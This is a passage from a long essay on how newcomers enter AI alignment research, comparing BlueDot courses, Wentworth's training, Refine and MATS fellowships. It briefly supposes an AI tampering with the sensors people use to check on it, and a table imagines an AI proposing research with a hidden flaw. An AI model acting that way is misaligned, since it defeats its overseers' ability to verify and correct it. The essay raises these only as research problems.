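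The courses also got faster. AI Safety Fundamentals' *AI Alignment Fast-Track* covered the material in five days and about 15 hours. In 2025 BlueDot Impact redesigned all its courses. Its *Course portfolio vision* explains that staff had concluded from OpenAI's o3 model that AI was progressing faster than before, and that they had interviewed more than 50 experts about what was needed. They organised the new courses around "defence-in-depth", the idea that several imperfect protections are safer than one.

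Ngo's course had newcomers compare research agendas, often through papers by the people who had proposed them, while the 2026 course has them compare layers of protection. After an introduction, its units cover training safer models, detecting danger, understanding AI and minimising harm. Someone who thinks in layers will tend to ask which layer needs more people. That question is useful, but focusing on it makes it easier to forget that some researchers think most of the layers will fail together.

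BlueDot Impact now teaches the arguments about strategy in a separate 25-hour course, *AGI Strategy*. In the fourth unit, participants study alternative strategies and objections and assess the situation for themselves. In the fifth, they choose a focus, study one area in depth and make a plan. The technical course ends similarly, with 1 hour 50 minutes for choosing a focus and an hour for writing a one-page plan.

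BlueDot has also become stricter about selecting people who will act. In April 2026 it said that it rejects more than half of applications to *AGI Strategy*, that the course is "not for passive learners", and that applicants should ask themselves whether they will act on it fully within six months. Staff wanted plans more specific than "apply for fellowships", which they said appeared in dozens of applications every round.

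Someone who wants to read alone can use the *AI Safety Atlas*, a free online textbook from the French Center for AI Safety with chapters on risks, strategies and technical problems. It suits people who want the problems explained at length before they look at who is working on them. Arb's yearly *Shallow review* is more useful afterwards. Its entries on individual agendas are short, but they give a theory of change and often point to critics, so a reader can use them as a first draft of the comparison table and then check it for errors. Readers can also use the review to find what a course left out.

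### What the courses have measured

The people who run these courses have published figures on attendance and projects. Jones (2024), in *Curriculum development retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)*, reported that 74% of participants attended the last taught session of BlueDot's March 2024 course and 36% submitted a project, compared with 44% and 17% for the 2023 course. BlueDot Impact's *AI Alignment June 2024 retro* reported that 50% of participants in the next round completed a project, and staff rated 56% of the submitted projects as high-quality, up from 42%. Attendance at the last taught session fell to 67%, perhaps because the course was a week longer.

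These are good numbers for a free online course. Participants also liked the core readings, which averaged 4.35 out of 5 across 6,118 ratings.

BlueDot also looked at the careers of the 342 people it made offers to for its 2022 course. Staff judged from their applications that 18 of them already worked on AI safety. In early 2024, staff searched for signs of what everyone was doing and sent out a survey. They counted 123 people working on AI safety roughly full-time, or 36% of the group.

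That is a large rise, but BlueDot didn't credit the course with all of it. Of the 105 additional people, 85 already wanted to work in the field when they applied, and staff thought the course had helped them enter it sooner. The other 20 hadn't expressed that interest, and staff believed most of them wouldn't be in the field without the course. By BlueDot's estimate, the course changed the career direction of at most about 6% of the people it accepted.

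Even that estimate has no comparison group. Thomas-Walters (2026), in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, audited 17 programmes, including BlueDot, MATS and SPAR, and found that none had published a comparison with rejected applicants or anyone else. Thomas-Walters also criticises BlueDot's 25% figure for "impactful roles", because BlueDot doesn't define an impactful role or give the number of graduates. Jamie Bernardi, who used to run the course, has himself said that people sign up because they are already interested, so it is hard to know what they would have done otherwise.

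None of these figures measures judgment. Someone who takes the course counts as a success if they join a hopeless agenda and as a failure if they correctly decide that none of the agendas is worth their time. The main benefit surveyors claim, a better choice between agendas, is therefore untested.

A test wouldn't be very hard to run. Before and after the course, BlueDot could give participants short papers from two unfamiliar agendas and ask them to identify each agenda's key assumption and the evidence that would refute it. Researchers from both agendas could mark the answers without knowing which were written before the course. Applicants who narrowly missed a place could do the same exercise for a small payment, which would show how much people improve without the course.

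Participants in BlueDot Impact's *Context Week* came closer to practising this sort of judgment. Over four days in August and September 2026, 24 people in Berkeley read primary sources, compared strategies and debated positions that staff assigned them. They also wrote memos about their career options. Arguing for a view you don't hold seems a good way to find out what it assumes, but the event was too small and short to show whether doing so leads to better choices.

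### Whose survey it is

A newcomer who takes a course to avoid inheriting a mentor's assumptions may inherit the course designers' assumptions instead. Agent foundations is the clearest case. In 2021 it shared a course week with interpretability. BlueDot Impact's *AI Alignment (2023)* gave it a unit to itself. By October 2024, BlueDot gave it two paragraphs on a page of topics the course didn't cover, a page that also included shard theory, cooperative AI and several others. BlueDot doesn't list it among the topics for the 2026 technical course.

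There may be good reasons for this. BlueDot said that the course mostly explored experimental agendas aimed at the kind of systems that exist today, and its hours are limited. But a participant in 2026 could finish the course believing they had seen the whole field, without encountering the view that the experimental agendas rest on confused concepts. Few participants look further on their own. Jones found that most optional readings in the March 2024 course had no more than 20 readers.

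Some courses favor one view more openly. *A short course on AGI safety from the GDM Alignment team* teaches Google DeepMind's own technical approach and invites people to apply for jobs there. According to *Reflections on Lens Academy AI Risk Fundamentals*, Lens Academy builds its course around *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that argues roughly what its title says. Either course could be good, but someone who took only the first would come away with a very different idea of the problem from someone who took only the second.

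People also disagree about which way BlueDot's course leans. A commenter on *Asking for AI Safety Career Advice* thought it might have "lost its way a bit" by paying too little attention to preventing existential risk, and recommended Ngo's older curriculum.

Discussion groups don't necessarily correct this. In one activity in the March 2024 course, participants voted on contested statements. Jones reported that they probably agreed too much, and that staff had to look for more controversial ones. Perhaps the first statements were too easy, but people who have just read the same four articles will often agree about them.

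In *Completing the BlueDot Technical AI Safety Course*, a software engineer describes coming away with a "working map" of parts of the field they hadn't seriously engaged with before, and the interpretability unit changed what they were working on. A survey is meant to prompt such changes, but it can also prompt them for reasons that have little to do with an agenda's merits, because it is hard for a participant to tell a promising agenda from a well-taught unit.

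The surveyor's best answer to these objections is to use more than one survey and look at what each leaves out. Comparing BlueDot's syllabus with Arb's list of agendas would take an evening. An apprentice can do the same by talking to a second mentor, but a mentor is much harder to find than a reading list.

Surveys also go out of date. Nanda labels his draft "extremely out of date", and its outline has no heading for AI control, which now takes up much of a unit in BlueDot's course. Someone who surveyed the field in 2021 and remembered only the list of agendas would find that list of little use now. If they had also learned how to find an agenda's assumptions, they could find those of AI control in an afternoon.

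### What a summary leaves out

Agendas look easier in summary than they are. For example, iterated distillation and amplification, which was prominent in Ngo's first curriculum, aims to build a very capable AI system without ever training one that people can't oversee. But Nanda calls it "notoriously hard to explain well".

In Nanda's version, researchers start with a weak system they trust, such as one that imitates a human assistant. They *amplify* it by giving many copies to a person, who can split a hard task among them. Then they *distil* the result by training a new, cheaper system to imitate the person and the copies working together. The new system is more capable than the first, and the researchers repeat the process with copies of the new one.

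This method has two difficulties that a reader can miss in a five-minute read, coming away with the impression that it mostly needs engineering. The first is that the risk compounds with repetition. If each round has a 98% chance of producing a system that is still trustworthy, the chance that it stays trustworthy through 20 rounds is only 67%. The second is that hard tasks must split into parts that can be solved separately, and it's far from obvious that having a new scientific idea can be split this way. Someone who tried to split up one real research problem would probably run into this second difficulty within an hour.

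Course designers have some incentive to smooth such things over. Jones reported that participants especially liked a summary of scalable oversight that BlueDot wrote because staff couldn't find a good introduction elsewhere. Some facilitators wanted easier readings than the papers in that session, and some participants found the interpretability papers difficult. Looking for clearer material is a sensible response, but sometimes a paper is difficult because the problem is difficult, and a participant who never encounters that difficulty will be too optimistic about the agenda.

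Many participants seem to want the harder material. They often named scalable oversight and interpretability as their favorite sessions because of the technical depth, and 6% of final survey respondents asked for more technical content. BlueDot added optional technical exercises.

So a summary can help a newcomer rule agendas out, but it is a poor basis for choosing between the last two or three. For each of those, the newcomer should read at least one original paper and one serious criticism, and try a small piece of the work, much as Nanda recommends. Ruth's survey plan sets aside weeks 11 to 14 for this.

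### When the reading doesn't stop

The reader of Nanda's guide who kept following links said they learned much less than they would have by just trying something. A better reading list wouldn't have solved this problem. People surveying the field are especially prone to it, because there is always another agenda to read about and they can always say that the choice is too important to rush.

Judging by the course figures, many people seem to stop when they have to move from reading to doing. In March 2024, attendance dropped by 20 percentage points, to 54%, between the last taught session and the first project session. The true drop in participation is a little smaller, since some people worked on projects without attending the sessions.

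But the drop seems to depend on how the course is run. BlueDot had put participants into new groups for the project phase, and several facilitators thought it was a mistake to separate people who had got to know each other. Others found the suggested projects too ambitious for beginners. Staff planned to keep the groups together and publish example projects, and project completion rose in the next round. People who survey alone have no group to keep them going, so they probably need an end date for their reading. That date should depend on what more reading is likely to change.

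The comparison table also helps when Ruth finds an article that says she should be working on something else, because she can check which entry it changes. If the article gives evidence that judges can't tell good arguments from bad ones, she should rethink her choice to work on debate. If it only says that another problem is more important, she can write down the claim and go back to her experiment.

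## The case for working out the problem oneself before either

Newcomers who join an agenda first adopt their mentor's assumptions, and those who survey the field first adopt the assumptions of whoever wrote the survey. Some researchers think both groups adopt them too early. They want newcomers to start by trying to solve the whole alignment problem themselves, and to commit to other people's ideas only once they know why their own plans fail.

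John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, is probably the best-known advocate of this view. In a guide for people who want to work as he does, he argued that alignment lacks the right concepts as well as the answers, so it needs people who aren't committed to established researchers' strategies. He thought newcomers' most common mistake was having no idea what the main obstacles are or how their work would help with them. He recommended starting from the questions the mathematician Richard Hamming used to ask his colleagues: what are the most important problems in your field, and why aren't you working on them?

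Wentworth recommends quite a lot of reading in his guide, partly so that independent researchers can explain their ideas to everyone else. But he wants them to read critically. He considers it a very promising sign if existing work looks obviously wrong to a newcomer in a way that most readers would miss.

Others are more wary of reading first. *Leveling Up*, a collection of advice for junior researchers (Orpheus16, 2023), includes a list of seven traps that Orpheus16 wrote with Thomas Larsen, one of Wentworth's former trainees. The first is thinking you have to know the literature before you can contribute ideas. Orpheus16 and Larsen say that some kinds of ideas come more easily before you read the literature, because other people's framings of the problem are hard to ignore once you know them. Another trap is working on a senior researcher's agenda without understanding how it would help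 solve alignment as a whole.

### The same few first ideas

Wentworth argued in *Most People Start With The Same Few Bad Ideas* (2022) that funding almost anyone who wants to try alignment research works only if they try different ideas, and that newcomers mostly try the same ones. He was responding to a suggestion people sometimes make, that funders should do this much as venture capitalists back many start-ups in the hope of one big success.

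Wentworth guessed that about 75% of newcomers from machine learning first propose some version of training an AI to help align AI. People who know fewer of the standard arguments tend to propose training on human feedback, or fixing problems as they come up. People with a background in theory often reinvent the idea of an AI that works out what people want by observing them or cooperating with them. Wentworth started with a version of this idea in about 2016.

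He also thought most newcomers took around five years to get from their first bad idea to something plausibly useful, but that they could go much faster by looking for problems in their own plans or arguing with people who would. He expected slower progress from people who focus on the technical details of one approach, especially at organisations built around a single agenda. So an apprentice could have several productive years and still be near the start of what Wentworth calls the "Path of Alignment Maturity".

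These figures are guesses. Wentworth described the post as personal impressions and said the five-year estimate came from very limited data. But the claim that beginners have similar ideas is plausible even without the figures, since most beginners have read the same introductions and know the same tools.

### Breaking your own plans

Wentworth tried to speed up this process in the summer of 2022, when he trained about a dozen MATS fellows. His main exercise was the "alignment game tree", in which participants list plans for aligning AI, then ways each plan could fail, then patches for those failures, then ways the patches could fail. The table illustrates a small part of a tree with made-up entries.

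| Plan | How it fails | Patch | How the patch fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train a model on human ratings of its answers | People give high ratings to answers that only look right | A second AI points out mistakes | People can't tell which AI is right |
| Train an AI to do alignment research | It proposes a method with a hidden flaw | Experts review every proposal | Experts miss flaws in work they don't fully understand |
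| Inspect the model's internals | The tools miss the part that matters | A more capable AI builds better tools | People can't check the new tools |

In all three plans, people end up unable to check the work of a system that knows more than they do. A newcomer who had only worked on the first plan might have seen this as a problem with human ratings. The exercise is supposed to expose recurring obstacles like this early, because Wentworth thinks most newcomers waste years on dead ends or on parts of the problem that don't matter much.

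In *MATS Models* (2022), he offers some evidence that the method works. He says that he and two other researchers, Paul Christiano and Scott Garrabrant, took very different paths to essentially the same subproblem, which is how to match the concepts people use with whatever an AI uses internally. Christiano got there within months of adopting a similar method, after years of working on other approaches.

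Wentworth seems a little inconsistent about what agreement shows. He takes it as a sign of shallow ideas among beginners, but as a sign that three experts have found the real obstacle. He could fairly answer that the experts agreed after breaking many plans, while the beginners hadn't broken any. But the experts also read one another's work, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent discoveries would be.

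The rest of the training was meant to keep Wentworth's opinions from influencing the participants. They worked in teams of three: a theorist, an experimentalist, and a third person who drew out the others' ideas and wrote them up. The third person was supposed to ask for examples and repeat ideas back, without suggesting solutions or pointing out flaws. Wentworth thinks someone else's idea can easily replace a vague new one without either person noticing.

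He also gave his trainees very little feedback on their ideas, because he didn't want them to get used to deferring to him. The exception was an exercise he called "train a shoulder John". For two days, participants presented ideas to Wentworth and tried to predict what he would say. They spent a third day doing the same with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of the field.

Neel Nanda recommends almost the same exercise to apprentices so that they absorb some of the mentor's taste. Wentworth instead wants them to have a separate model of the mentor that they can consult and then ignore.

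### What the three-year estimate is worth

Wentworth's "very tentative and subjective impression" was that the programme saved the median participant about three years. By the end, the projects they proposed seemed about as good as those of a typical person three years further along.

This is Wentworth's opinion of a course he designed and taught. He judged the results by his own idea of a good project and compared the participants with a five-year path that he had also estimated. He had no comparison group, and he made the judgment that same summer, before anyone could know how the participants' research would turn out. Participants who had learned to predict his opinions would also have looked more mature to him, whether or not their ideas had improved.

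One participant's account suggests a smaller effect. In a testimonial published by MATS, Larsen says he learned about alignment more than three times as fast as he would have alone. Over a three-month programme, tripling someone's speed would save about six months. Testimonials are weak evidence too, and Larsen would otherwise have studied a branch of mathematics because he liked it.

Other trainees have described in more detail how the method works. In *How (not) to choose a research project*, Garrett, Chu and Johannes describe three weeks under Wentworth in which they dropped two projects. The first was a general procedure for finding exact definitions of intuitive concepts, such as roundness. They hoped to apply it later to concepts like "agency", but gave it up after reading a book on probability theory and talking to another alignment researcher. The second was an improved version of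 information theory. They dropped it when Yudkowsky asked for a concrete example of how it would help solve alignment and they didn't have one. They settled on studying how reinforcement learning changes a language model's weights, to find out what makes a model behave more like an agent.

Wentworth suggests counting how often people switch projects as a rough measure of progress, and by that measure the team did very well. But both times they changed their minds after talking to someone more experienced, so they didn't find the fatal flaws entirely by themselves.

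They had mapped the obstacles to alignment without reading earlier proposals, to avoid being anchored by them. Afterwards they thought the map would have been better if they had checked where other researchers had got stuck. They tentatively recommend making one map before reading other people's work and another afterwards. Ruth could do this in two weekends, one before her introductory course and one after it.

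Reading also mattered in Wentworth's next round of training. *Content and Takeaways from SERI MATS Training Program with John Wentworth*, by a participant called Rohan, describes a first-day exercise in which participants had to find something to disagree about with a partner. Rohan noticed that he mostly didn't have views of his own yet. The next day's exercise, the game tree, required participants to know existing proposals and their weaknesses from memory. When they repeated it in week five, Wentworth told them to look at some published criticisms first.

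### Who questions the critic?

The statistician Radford Neal was one of several researchers who raised objections under Wentworth's 2022 post. He imagined a newcomer proposing one idea after another while a more experienced person explained why each wouldn't work. Perhaps the field needs someone who can see that one of those explanations is wrong, and newcomers used to accepting a mentor's dismissals are unlikely to do that. Neal thought a dismissal was easier to question in a paper than in conversation with a mentor.

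Wentworth replied that he wasn't proposing this. He wants newcomers to look for holes in their own plans, preferably with peers, and with only occasional feedback from experienced people.

That answers Neal's objection to the way mentors give feedback, but a teacher can influence people without giving any. Wentworth chose the exercises, and he hoped the game tree would lead people to problems like the one he was working on. Garrett's team also took his opinion seriously. They were excited when he told them their first project was the best he had heard yet, but they later decided it was a silly thing to work on. They thought he had praised it because he had seen only a few projects by then, and the others were even worse.

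Jan Kulveit, an alignment researcher, worried about the imagined mentors. He thought the field had probably suffered from too many people training a "shoulder Eliezer", which pushed them to think in a crude version of Yudkowsky's concepts. Wentworth said he had chosen the exercise's framing to prevent this. When he disagreed with one participant, the participant would say that his "John model" had predicted the objection, so the participant's own view evidently differed from the model's. Wentworth admitted that this wasn't quite direct evidence that the participant still thought in his own concepts.

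Someone can disagree with a mentor's conclusions and still frame every question the way the mentor does. Garrett and colleagues report that once they had run out of rules for choosing a project, Chu pretended to be Wentworth and came up with five more within minutes. This is a good trick, and it suggests that imagining the mentor produced ideas as well as criticism.

Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, objected to the word "bad". He thought training AI to help with alignment was a reasonable direction, although nobody knew how to make it work yet. He thought the newcomers' mistake was to present a whole research topic as a solution. Wentworth didn't reply to this comment, but he has written a series of posts on why he expects such proposals to fail.

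Within a year of Wentworth's post, OpenAI had adopted the newcomers' favourite idea as its official plan. AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), a podcast interview with one of the leaders of OpenAI's new alignment team, describes the aim as building a trustworthy human-level AI alignment researcher and using it to solve the rest of the problem. The team gave itself four years. Anthropic now experiments with AI agents as alignment researchers, and its *Automated Alignment Researchers* reports that giving each agent a different starting point, even a vague one, "helped a lot". The agents seem to benefit from some of the variety that Wentworth thought newcomers lacked.

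Hubinger was right that the idea could support a research programme, but this doesn't show that the programme will succeed. Anthropic says it chose to automate work on known alignment failures partly because benchmarks can measure success there. It contrasts this work with tasks that are harder to supervise, such as *eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK), which means getting a model to report what it knows even when people can't check its answers. Wentworth would probably say that the hard part of the problem is still unsolved.

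Other commenters thought that people in the field reject ideas too easily. One worried that, because no plan is guaranteed to work, researchers who abandon each one at the first possible failure will end up with only undeveloped ideas. Wentworth answered that advanced AI is certain to bring surprises, so a plan that can't withstand a surprise will fail. Quintin Pope replied that people reason badly without experiments, and that the stated reasons for dismissing ideas are often wrong.

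Wentworth conceded that nobody could prove such things either way in so young a field. He thought most people should ignore ideas that look unlikely to work, while one or two look into each of them in case everyone else is mistaken. That seems a sensible way to spread effort, but a newcomer working alone can't tell whether one or two people are already looking into an idea without surveying the field.

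### Refine

Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, ran a programme in 2022 to produce researchers with ideas of their own. Adam Shimi, who led it, believed no existing agenda would solve alignment and that the field needed many more approaches. He thought programmes like MATS mostly trained people for established agendas, because newcomers learned to see the problem as their mentors did. People who tried to start alone got almost no feedback.

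Shimi's answer was Refine, which he modelled on start-up incubators. It paid five people a stipend and covered their travel and housing from August to October. Two already knew the field well, two had thought a lot about alignment on their own, and one was fairly new to it.

They were to spend the first two weeks on the history and philosophy of science and on how anyone can know things about alignment. In the other ten weeks, they would repeatedly propose an idea, discuss its assumptions and failings with Shimi, and then either develop it or write up what they had learned and move on. Shimi acted as a "generalist" mentor, whose role was to see what was valuable or wrong in almost any approach rather than direct them towards an agenda of his own. Five established researchers, including Wentworth and Hubinger, agreed to judge at least some of the results.

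In Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine*, published that November, Shimi scored the programme at zero out of five. Two participants were pursuing their own research ideas, but these weren't radically different from existing approaches. One was still working out an idea, one had found a neglected way to help the field grow, and one wanted to learn more before doing alignment research.

All five participants said they would highly recommend Refine and that it had been more useful than what they would otherwise have done. They had published about 25 posts, and several alignment researchers told Shimi that the participants had come to understand the problem deeply. Some had worked on alignment before they arrived, though, so not all of that understanding came from Refine.

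Shimi blamed the result on the way he had run the programme. He had advertised in the usual online communities and got applicants who were similar in many ways. Most of the people he picked did well on the traits that independent work requires, such as generating ideas and coping with the emotional and material difficulties, but he thought each of them needed to improve on at least one. The sessions had also mostly been feedback on ideas and discussion of two frameworks that Shimi, a generalist, had been developing, "Unbounded Atomic Optimization" and "Epistemological Vigilance", so the participants still spent much of their time on a mentor's concepts even though they had avoided a specialist's.

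He had built the programme to protect newcomers from inherited ideas, but he ended up thinking that they needed to know the existing ones first. He thought a better version would start with exercises in finding holes in models of alignment and with "a sweeping tour of the state of the art", which is a survey.

Shimi decided not to run Refine again. He thought that MATS was doing a good job and was willing to adopt some of Refine's ideas. He had also come to doubt the goal of training people to find new directions, because it leaves the next generation to work out what would solve alignment, and he preferred to work on that himself.

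In a later discussion, a commenter who had talked to Shimi about Refine called his measure of success a bit harsh. The commenter thought that even a programme that did everything right would rarely produce a completely new direction, and that variations on existing approaches would be the most common kind of success. They also thought three months was clearly too short. Another commenter suggested asking established researchers whether the participants seemed well on the way to promising new directions.

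The arithmetic supports them. If each participant had a 10% chance of producing a radically new agenda, a group of five would produce none 59% of the time. At 25% each, the group would still produce none 24% of the time. Refine's result is good evidence only against the idea that about half of such people would succeed within three months, which probably nobody in the field believed.

### Alice, Bob and the easier problem

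Wentworth had become much more pessimistic by December 2024. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), he compares alignment researchers to the drunk in the old joke who looks for his keys under the streetlight because the light is better there. He explains how this could happen even if everyone means well.

Wentworth imagines two computer science graduates who enter the field together. Alice spends a few months on ELK, learns why it is hard, correctly sees that she is making no progress, and moves to technical governance. Bob spends the same months on debate and gets some small but tangible results. Wentworth thinks these results do nothing for the problems that matter, but Bob feels he is making progress, so he carries on and funders keep paying him.

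Suppose 100 people start on each problem. In each round of funding, 60% of those on the easier problem and 10% of those on the harder one have results to show and keep going. After one round, 60 people remain on the easier problem and 10 on the harder one. After two rounds, 36 and 1 remain. These numbers would be the same even if only the harder problem mattered.

The argument therefore shows only that a newcomer shouldn't take an agenda's popularity, or a pleasant first month on it, as much evidence of its importance. The easy problems could still be the right ones, as Wentworth acknowledges, so Bob isn't necessarily wasting his time.

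Wentworth thinks people also avoid hard problems without any pressure from funders. His third character, Carol, realises that an AI could tamper with the sensors people use to check on it. She wonders whether anyone could solve the problem without trusting the sensors, sees nowhere to start, and goes back to something easier within seconds. Afterwards she finds a reason the easier work is useful.

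One commenter thought Wentworth was "massively overconfident" about both ELK and debate, since nobody has proved that either is hopeless or that imperfect versions of them won't help. Another pointed out that many AI academics dismissed work on making language models larger, though that turned out to be how the field advanced. Wentworth partly agreed in the case of interpretability, saying it might be on track to handle the core problems if the field had about ten times as long as it seems to have. A reader argued in a later review of *The Field of AI Alignment* that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is sensible prioritising, because people should prefer problems they can make progress on.

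Wentworth also changed his mind about training. In 2022 he called speeding up newcomers one of the most tractable ways to help the field. Two years later he said he had tried it and now thought nothing replaces years of technical study. He wanted to recruit people with roughly the skills of a physics postdoc, who he said tend to see ways to approach the hard problems when others see none.

Orpheus16 and Larsen disagree with Wentworth. They list spending years on the mathematics behind alignment as one of seven traps, and give his study guide as an example. They think a newcomer can get near the frontier in six months to a year. If Wentworth is right, most people who try to work out the problem for themselves will stall because they don't know enough, however independently they think.

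### What it costs to try

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen spent about a decade on what he considers the core of the problem, designing an AI that does what people would want. In *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment* (2025), he doesn't especially recommend that others do the same. He thinks the work is extremely hard and that stopping AGI development matters more. His advice is for people who want to try anyway, and he says he gives no evidence for it.

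He tells newcomers to assume they already defer to other people on many important questions. They can't stop all at once, so they should find out where they defer and gradually investigate those questions themselves, starting with the ones that determine what they work on. He suggests reading some of Yudkowsky's less mathematical writing and not much more, because the field hasn't stated its problems well enough for anyone to learn them by reading.

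Most of the work he recommends is breaking proposals, perhaps five or ten times as often as a newcomer otherwise would. He advises beginners to start with complete plans for a safe AI, because someone who studies only one component may not notice that the plan has moved the difficulty into another. When a proposal fails, he suggests they try to state a rule that would exclude many similar ones, then look for exceptions.

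He asks mentors to keep their advice abstract. A climbing coach following this approach might suggest that a climber try a wider range of moves, but wouldn't say where to put a foot.

Benson-Tilsen warns that people who work out the problem themselves first will have less funding, fewer collaborators and less mentorship, and he thinks it is fine to decide against doing so for those reasons. He says the obvious way to test whether newcomers can contribute is for funders to pay them for one to four years of fresh investigation, but he admits that this is expensive.

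He has suggested a less demanding version to about ten people, which is to get a job, spend five hours a week thinking about alignment from scratch, and do more if it goes well. He isn't sure it has worked for anyone, except perhaps a few people who ended up at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, himself included. He guesses that people usually adopt the opinions of wherever they work and lose the energy for serious inquiry of their own.

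Steven Byrnes managed something similar. He took up alignment as a hobby in 2019 alongside a full-time job, hoping at most to write helpful comments on other people's posts. His first original ideas turned out to be bad. He then blogged about different ones for about a year before applying for a grant. The fund refused, but another funder offered him one a few months later. But his first step had been to write a talk summarising the field for beginners.

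## How fellowships combine the two, and how to choose a first mentor

Benson-Tilsen guesses that people usually adopt the opinions common where they work. Fellowship organizers hope to limit this while keeping the advantages of joining one agenda early. A MATS fellow works in one mentor's stream but also hears regularly about other agendas and has to explain in writing how their own project would help.

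### The T-model

Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, described this approach in 2023 as the "T-model of research". The bar of the T usually stands for wide knowledge and the stem for one deep specialism. In Kidd's version, breadth means reading the literature, collecting methods and noticing gaps, while depth means forming testable hypotheses, carrying out the research and setting checkpoints.

MATS has called the model's third part both "originality" and "epistemology", with nearly the same techniques under each name. One is *back-chaining*, or starting from the final problem and asking what someone would have to solve to reach it. In another, a builder proposes a plan and a breaker looks for ways it could fail, much as in Wentworth's game tree. Fellows can also ask how they would solve a problem with unlimited time and computing power, to see which difficulties would remain.

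So MATS wants its fellows to survey the field, practise a craft and think for themselves, though not in equal amounts. In summer 2025, it held seminars and workshops two or three times a week, which would take up at most 8% of a 40-hour week if each lasted an hour.

Halfway through, the programme also requires each fellow to write a Research Plan that names a threat from AI, gives a theory of change for reducing it, and sets out a project. A fellow whose only reasons for working on interpretability are her mentor's must at least write them down for someone else to read. In winter 2023–24, ten MATS alumni graded the plans, with a median score of 76 out of 100. But a fellow can argue well for a project without having compared it with any others.

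Fellows in that cohort rated themselves out of ten at the start and end of the programme. Their ratings rose most for understanding of the major organisations' agendas, by 1.93 points, compared with 1.53 for technical skill, 1.35 for research taste and 1.25 for theory of change. Such a large gain in breadth is mildly encouraging, because the programme was built around depth. But these are self-ratings with no comparison group, and ten weeks is long enough to learn what other organisations do but probably not to judge whether they are right.

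### Someone other than the mentor to talk to

A fellow who starts to doubt the agenda may not want to tell their mentor, whose endorsement they need for an extension. In winter 2022–23, MATS introduced "scholar support" staff, who offered fellows one-to-one sessions on planning, productivity and research obstacles. These staff didn't usually meet the mentors. MATS called the sessions "air-gapped" from evaluation, meaning that what fellows said wasn't supposed to reach the people assessing them.

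A year later MATS replaced this service with research managers, who checked in with fellows every week and, according to MATS's *Winter 2024*, "provided structured reports to mentors". Fellows no longer had to ask for help before anyone noticed a problem, and a manager could see when several of one mentor's fellows were stuck on the same thing. The median fellow estimated that research management helped them accomplish 10% more.

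The change also weakened the separation. One mentor liked being able to find out things the fellow hadn't mentioned directly. MATS had planned for managers to pass on information with the fellow's consent, and one manager used to let fellows edit the reports before he or she sent them. Separate community managers handled personal and health problems.

Research management has since become standard. The *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* reports that MATS offered it to every fellow in that extension by default. In 2026, most fellows meet a research manager every week. A new fellow should probably ask at the first meeting what goes into the reports.

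### From a course to optional discussions

MATS has changed how it teaches breadth several times.

| Cohort | What MATS provided |
|---|---|
| Up to summer 2023 | Alignment 201, a course from AI Safety Fundamentals; seminars; in winter 2022–23, workshops on research strategy |
| Winter 2023–24 | Seven weekly discussions of AI strategy, which fellows attended unless they opted out; 12 guest seminars |
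| Spring 2024 extension | Weekly short talks at the London office, plus Thursday talks from outside organisations |
| Summer 2024, as planned | Revised discussion groups, which fellows had to opt into |
| Summer 2025 | Seminars and workshops two or three times a week |
| Autumn 2026 | Regular seminars and workshops |

In winter 2023–24, MATS wrote its own discussion course because Alignment 201 was designed for people studying remotely with less time and little supervision. The new course covered the disagreements about strategy that mattered most to fellows' research. The median fellow attended four of the seven sessions, and about 57% would have preferred fewer, which isn't surprising given that they had ten weeks to finish a project.

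MATS made the groups optional to avoid taking time from people unlikely to benefit. That is reasonable, but people already sure of their agenda may be the most likely to skip a discussion of its weaknesses.

The seminars were more popular, with an average rating of 6.8 out of 10. A 10 meant that a talk had significantly changed the fellow's research interests or priorities, so most talks probably didn't do that.

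By 2025 MATS expected applicants to do some of their surveying before the fellowship. It described its ideal applicant as knowing the field about as well as someone who had completed AI Safety Fundamentals' alignment course, and told successful applicants who hadn't taken the course to do so before they started. Taking such a course before applying can help a newcomer choose a stream, while after they accept an offer it's a bit late to act on what they learn about the alternatives.

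### How many approaches the field needs

In 2023 Roman Leventov, who writes about alignment theory, asked MATS to broaden its programme with many more seminars on the philosophy and methodology of science, adding hours if necessary. He also suggested holding talks on ethics and inviting philosophers of mind such as Thomas Metzinger and Andy Clark.

Kidd replied that MATS already ran workshops on research strategy and planned more. He thought most fellows would gain more from studying what their own project required than from a seminar on ethics. He was interested in hearing from Metzinger or Clark, but worried about encouraging fellows to anthropomorphize advanced AI too much.

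They also discussed how much originality to encourage. Leventov thought that, with limited resources and little time, the field should develop perhaps five to seven conceptual approaches to alignment, or even fewer. He disagreed with Adam Shimi, who had started Refine because he wanted many more.

Leventov argued that each approach captures part of what people value, and that a portfolio of more than three or four sound ones would capture almost all of it. The choice of approaches would then matter little. Those that already had momentum were the most likely to be used, so he thought most new effort should go into them. He exempted work outside alignment theory, such as information security and governance, where he wanted nearly as much originality as possible.

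How much several approaches cover together depends on whether they miss different things. If each covers 60% of what matters and their gaps are unrelated, four of them cover about 97%. But if all four miss the same 20%, together they can't cover more than 80%, and adding a fifth that also misses it won't raise that limit.

Kidd said MATS didn't aim to maximise originality, but he thought the field might need radically new methods. He worried that aligning a model usually makes it less capable for the same effort, so developers who skipped alignment could get ahead. Leventov thought there was about a 10% chance that this worry was valid.

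If Leventov is right, a newcomer loses little by joining an established stream, but if Shimi is right, the most important agenda may not have a mentor yet. MATS's record suggests that new agendas can start inside streams. MATS credits its fellows with helping to develop seven agendas, including activation engineering, the family of methods that steering belongs to. "Helping" could mean many things, and the mentors presumably supplied some of the ideas.

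### How a stream gets its fellows

MATS selects mentors first and then looks for fellows who suit them, because it thinks mentors are the best judges of who could contribute to their projects. In 2026, applicants can apply to any of seven tracks, and those who progress can apply to as many streams within them as they like. They may have to complete interviews, coding assessments or work tests, or submit writing samples, and MATS may contact their references. MATS compares the process to applying to PhD supervisors.

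The application tasks vary a lot by mentor. In winter 2023–24, Neel Nanda asked applicants to spend about 10 hours, and no more than 16, trying to make progress on a small open problem in interpretability. David Dalrymple asked applicants for their favourite definition of a stochastic hybrid system, a mathematical model that combines gradual change, sudden jumps and chance. Acceptance rates also varied by mentor, from 2.6% to 33%.

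Applicants can apply to any number of streams, but their time is limited. For summer 2025, MATS advised that one strong application might be worth more than moderate applications to several mentors. An applicant who needs ten hours for each strong application might have time for three.

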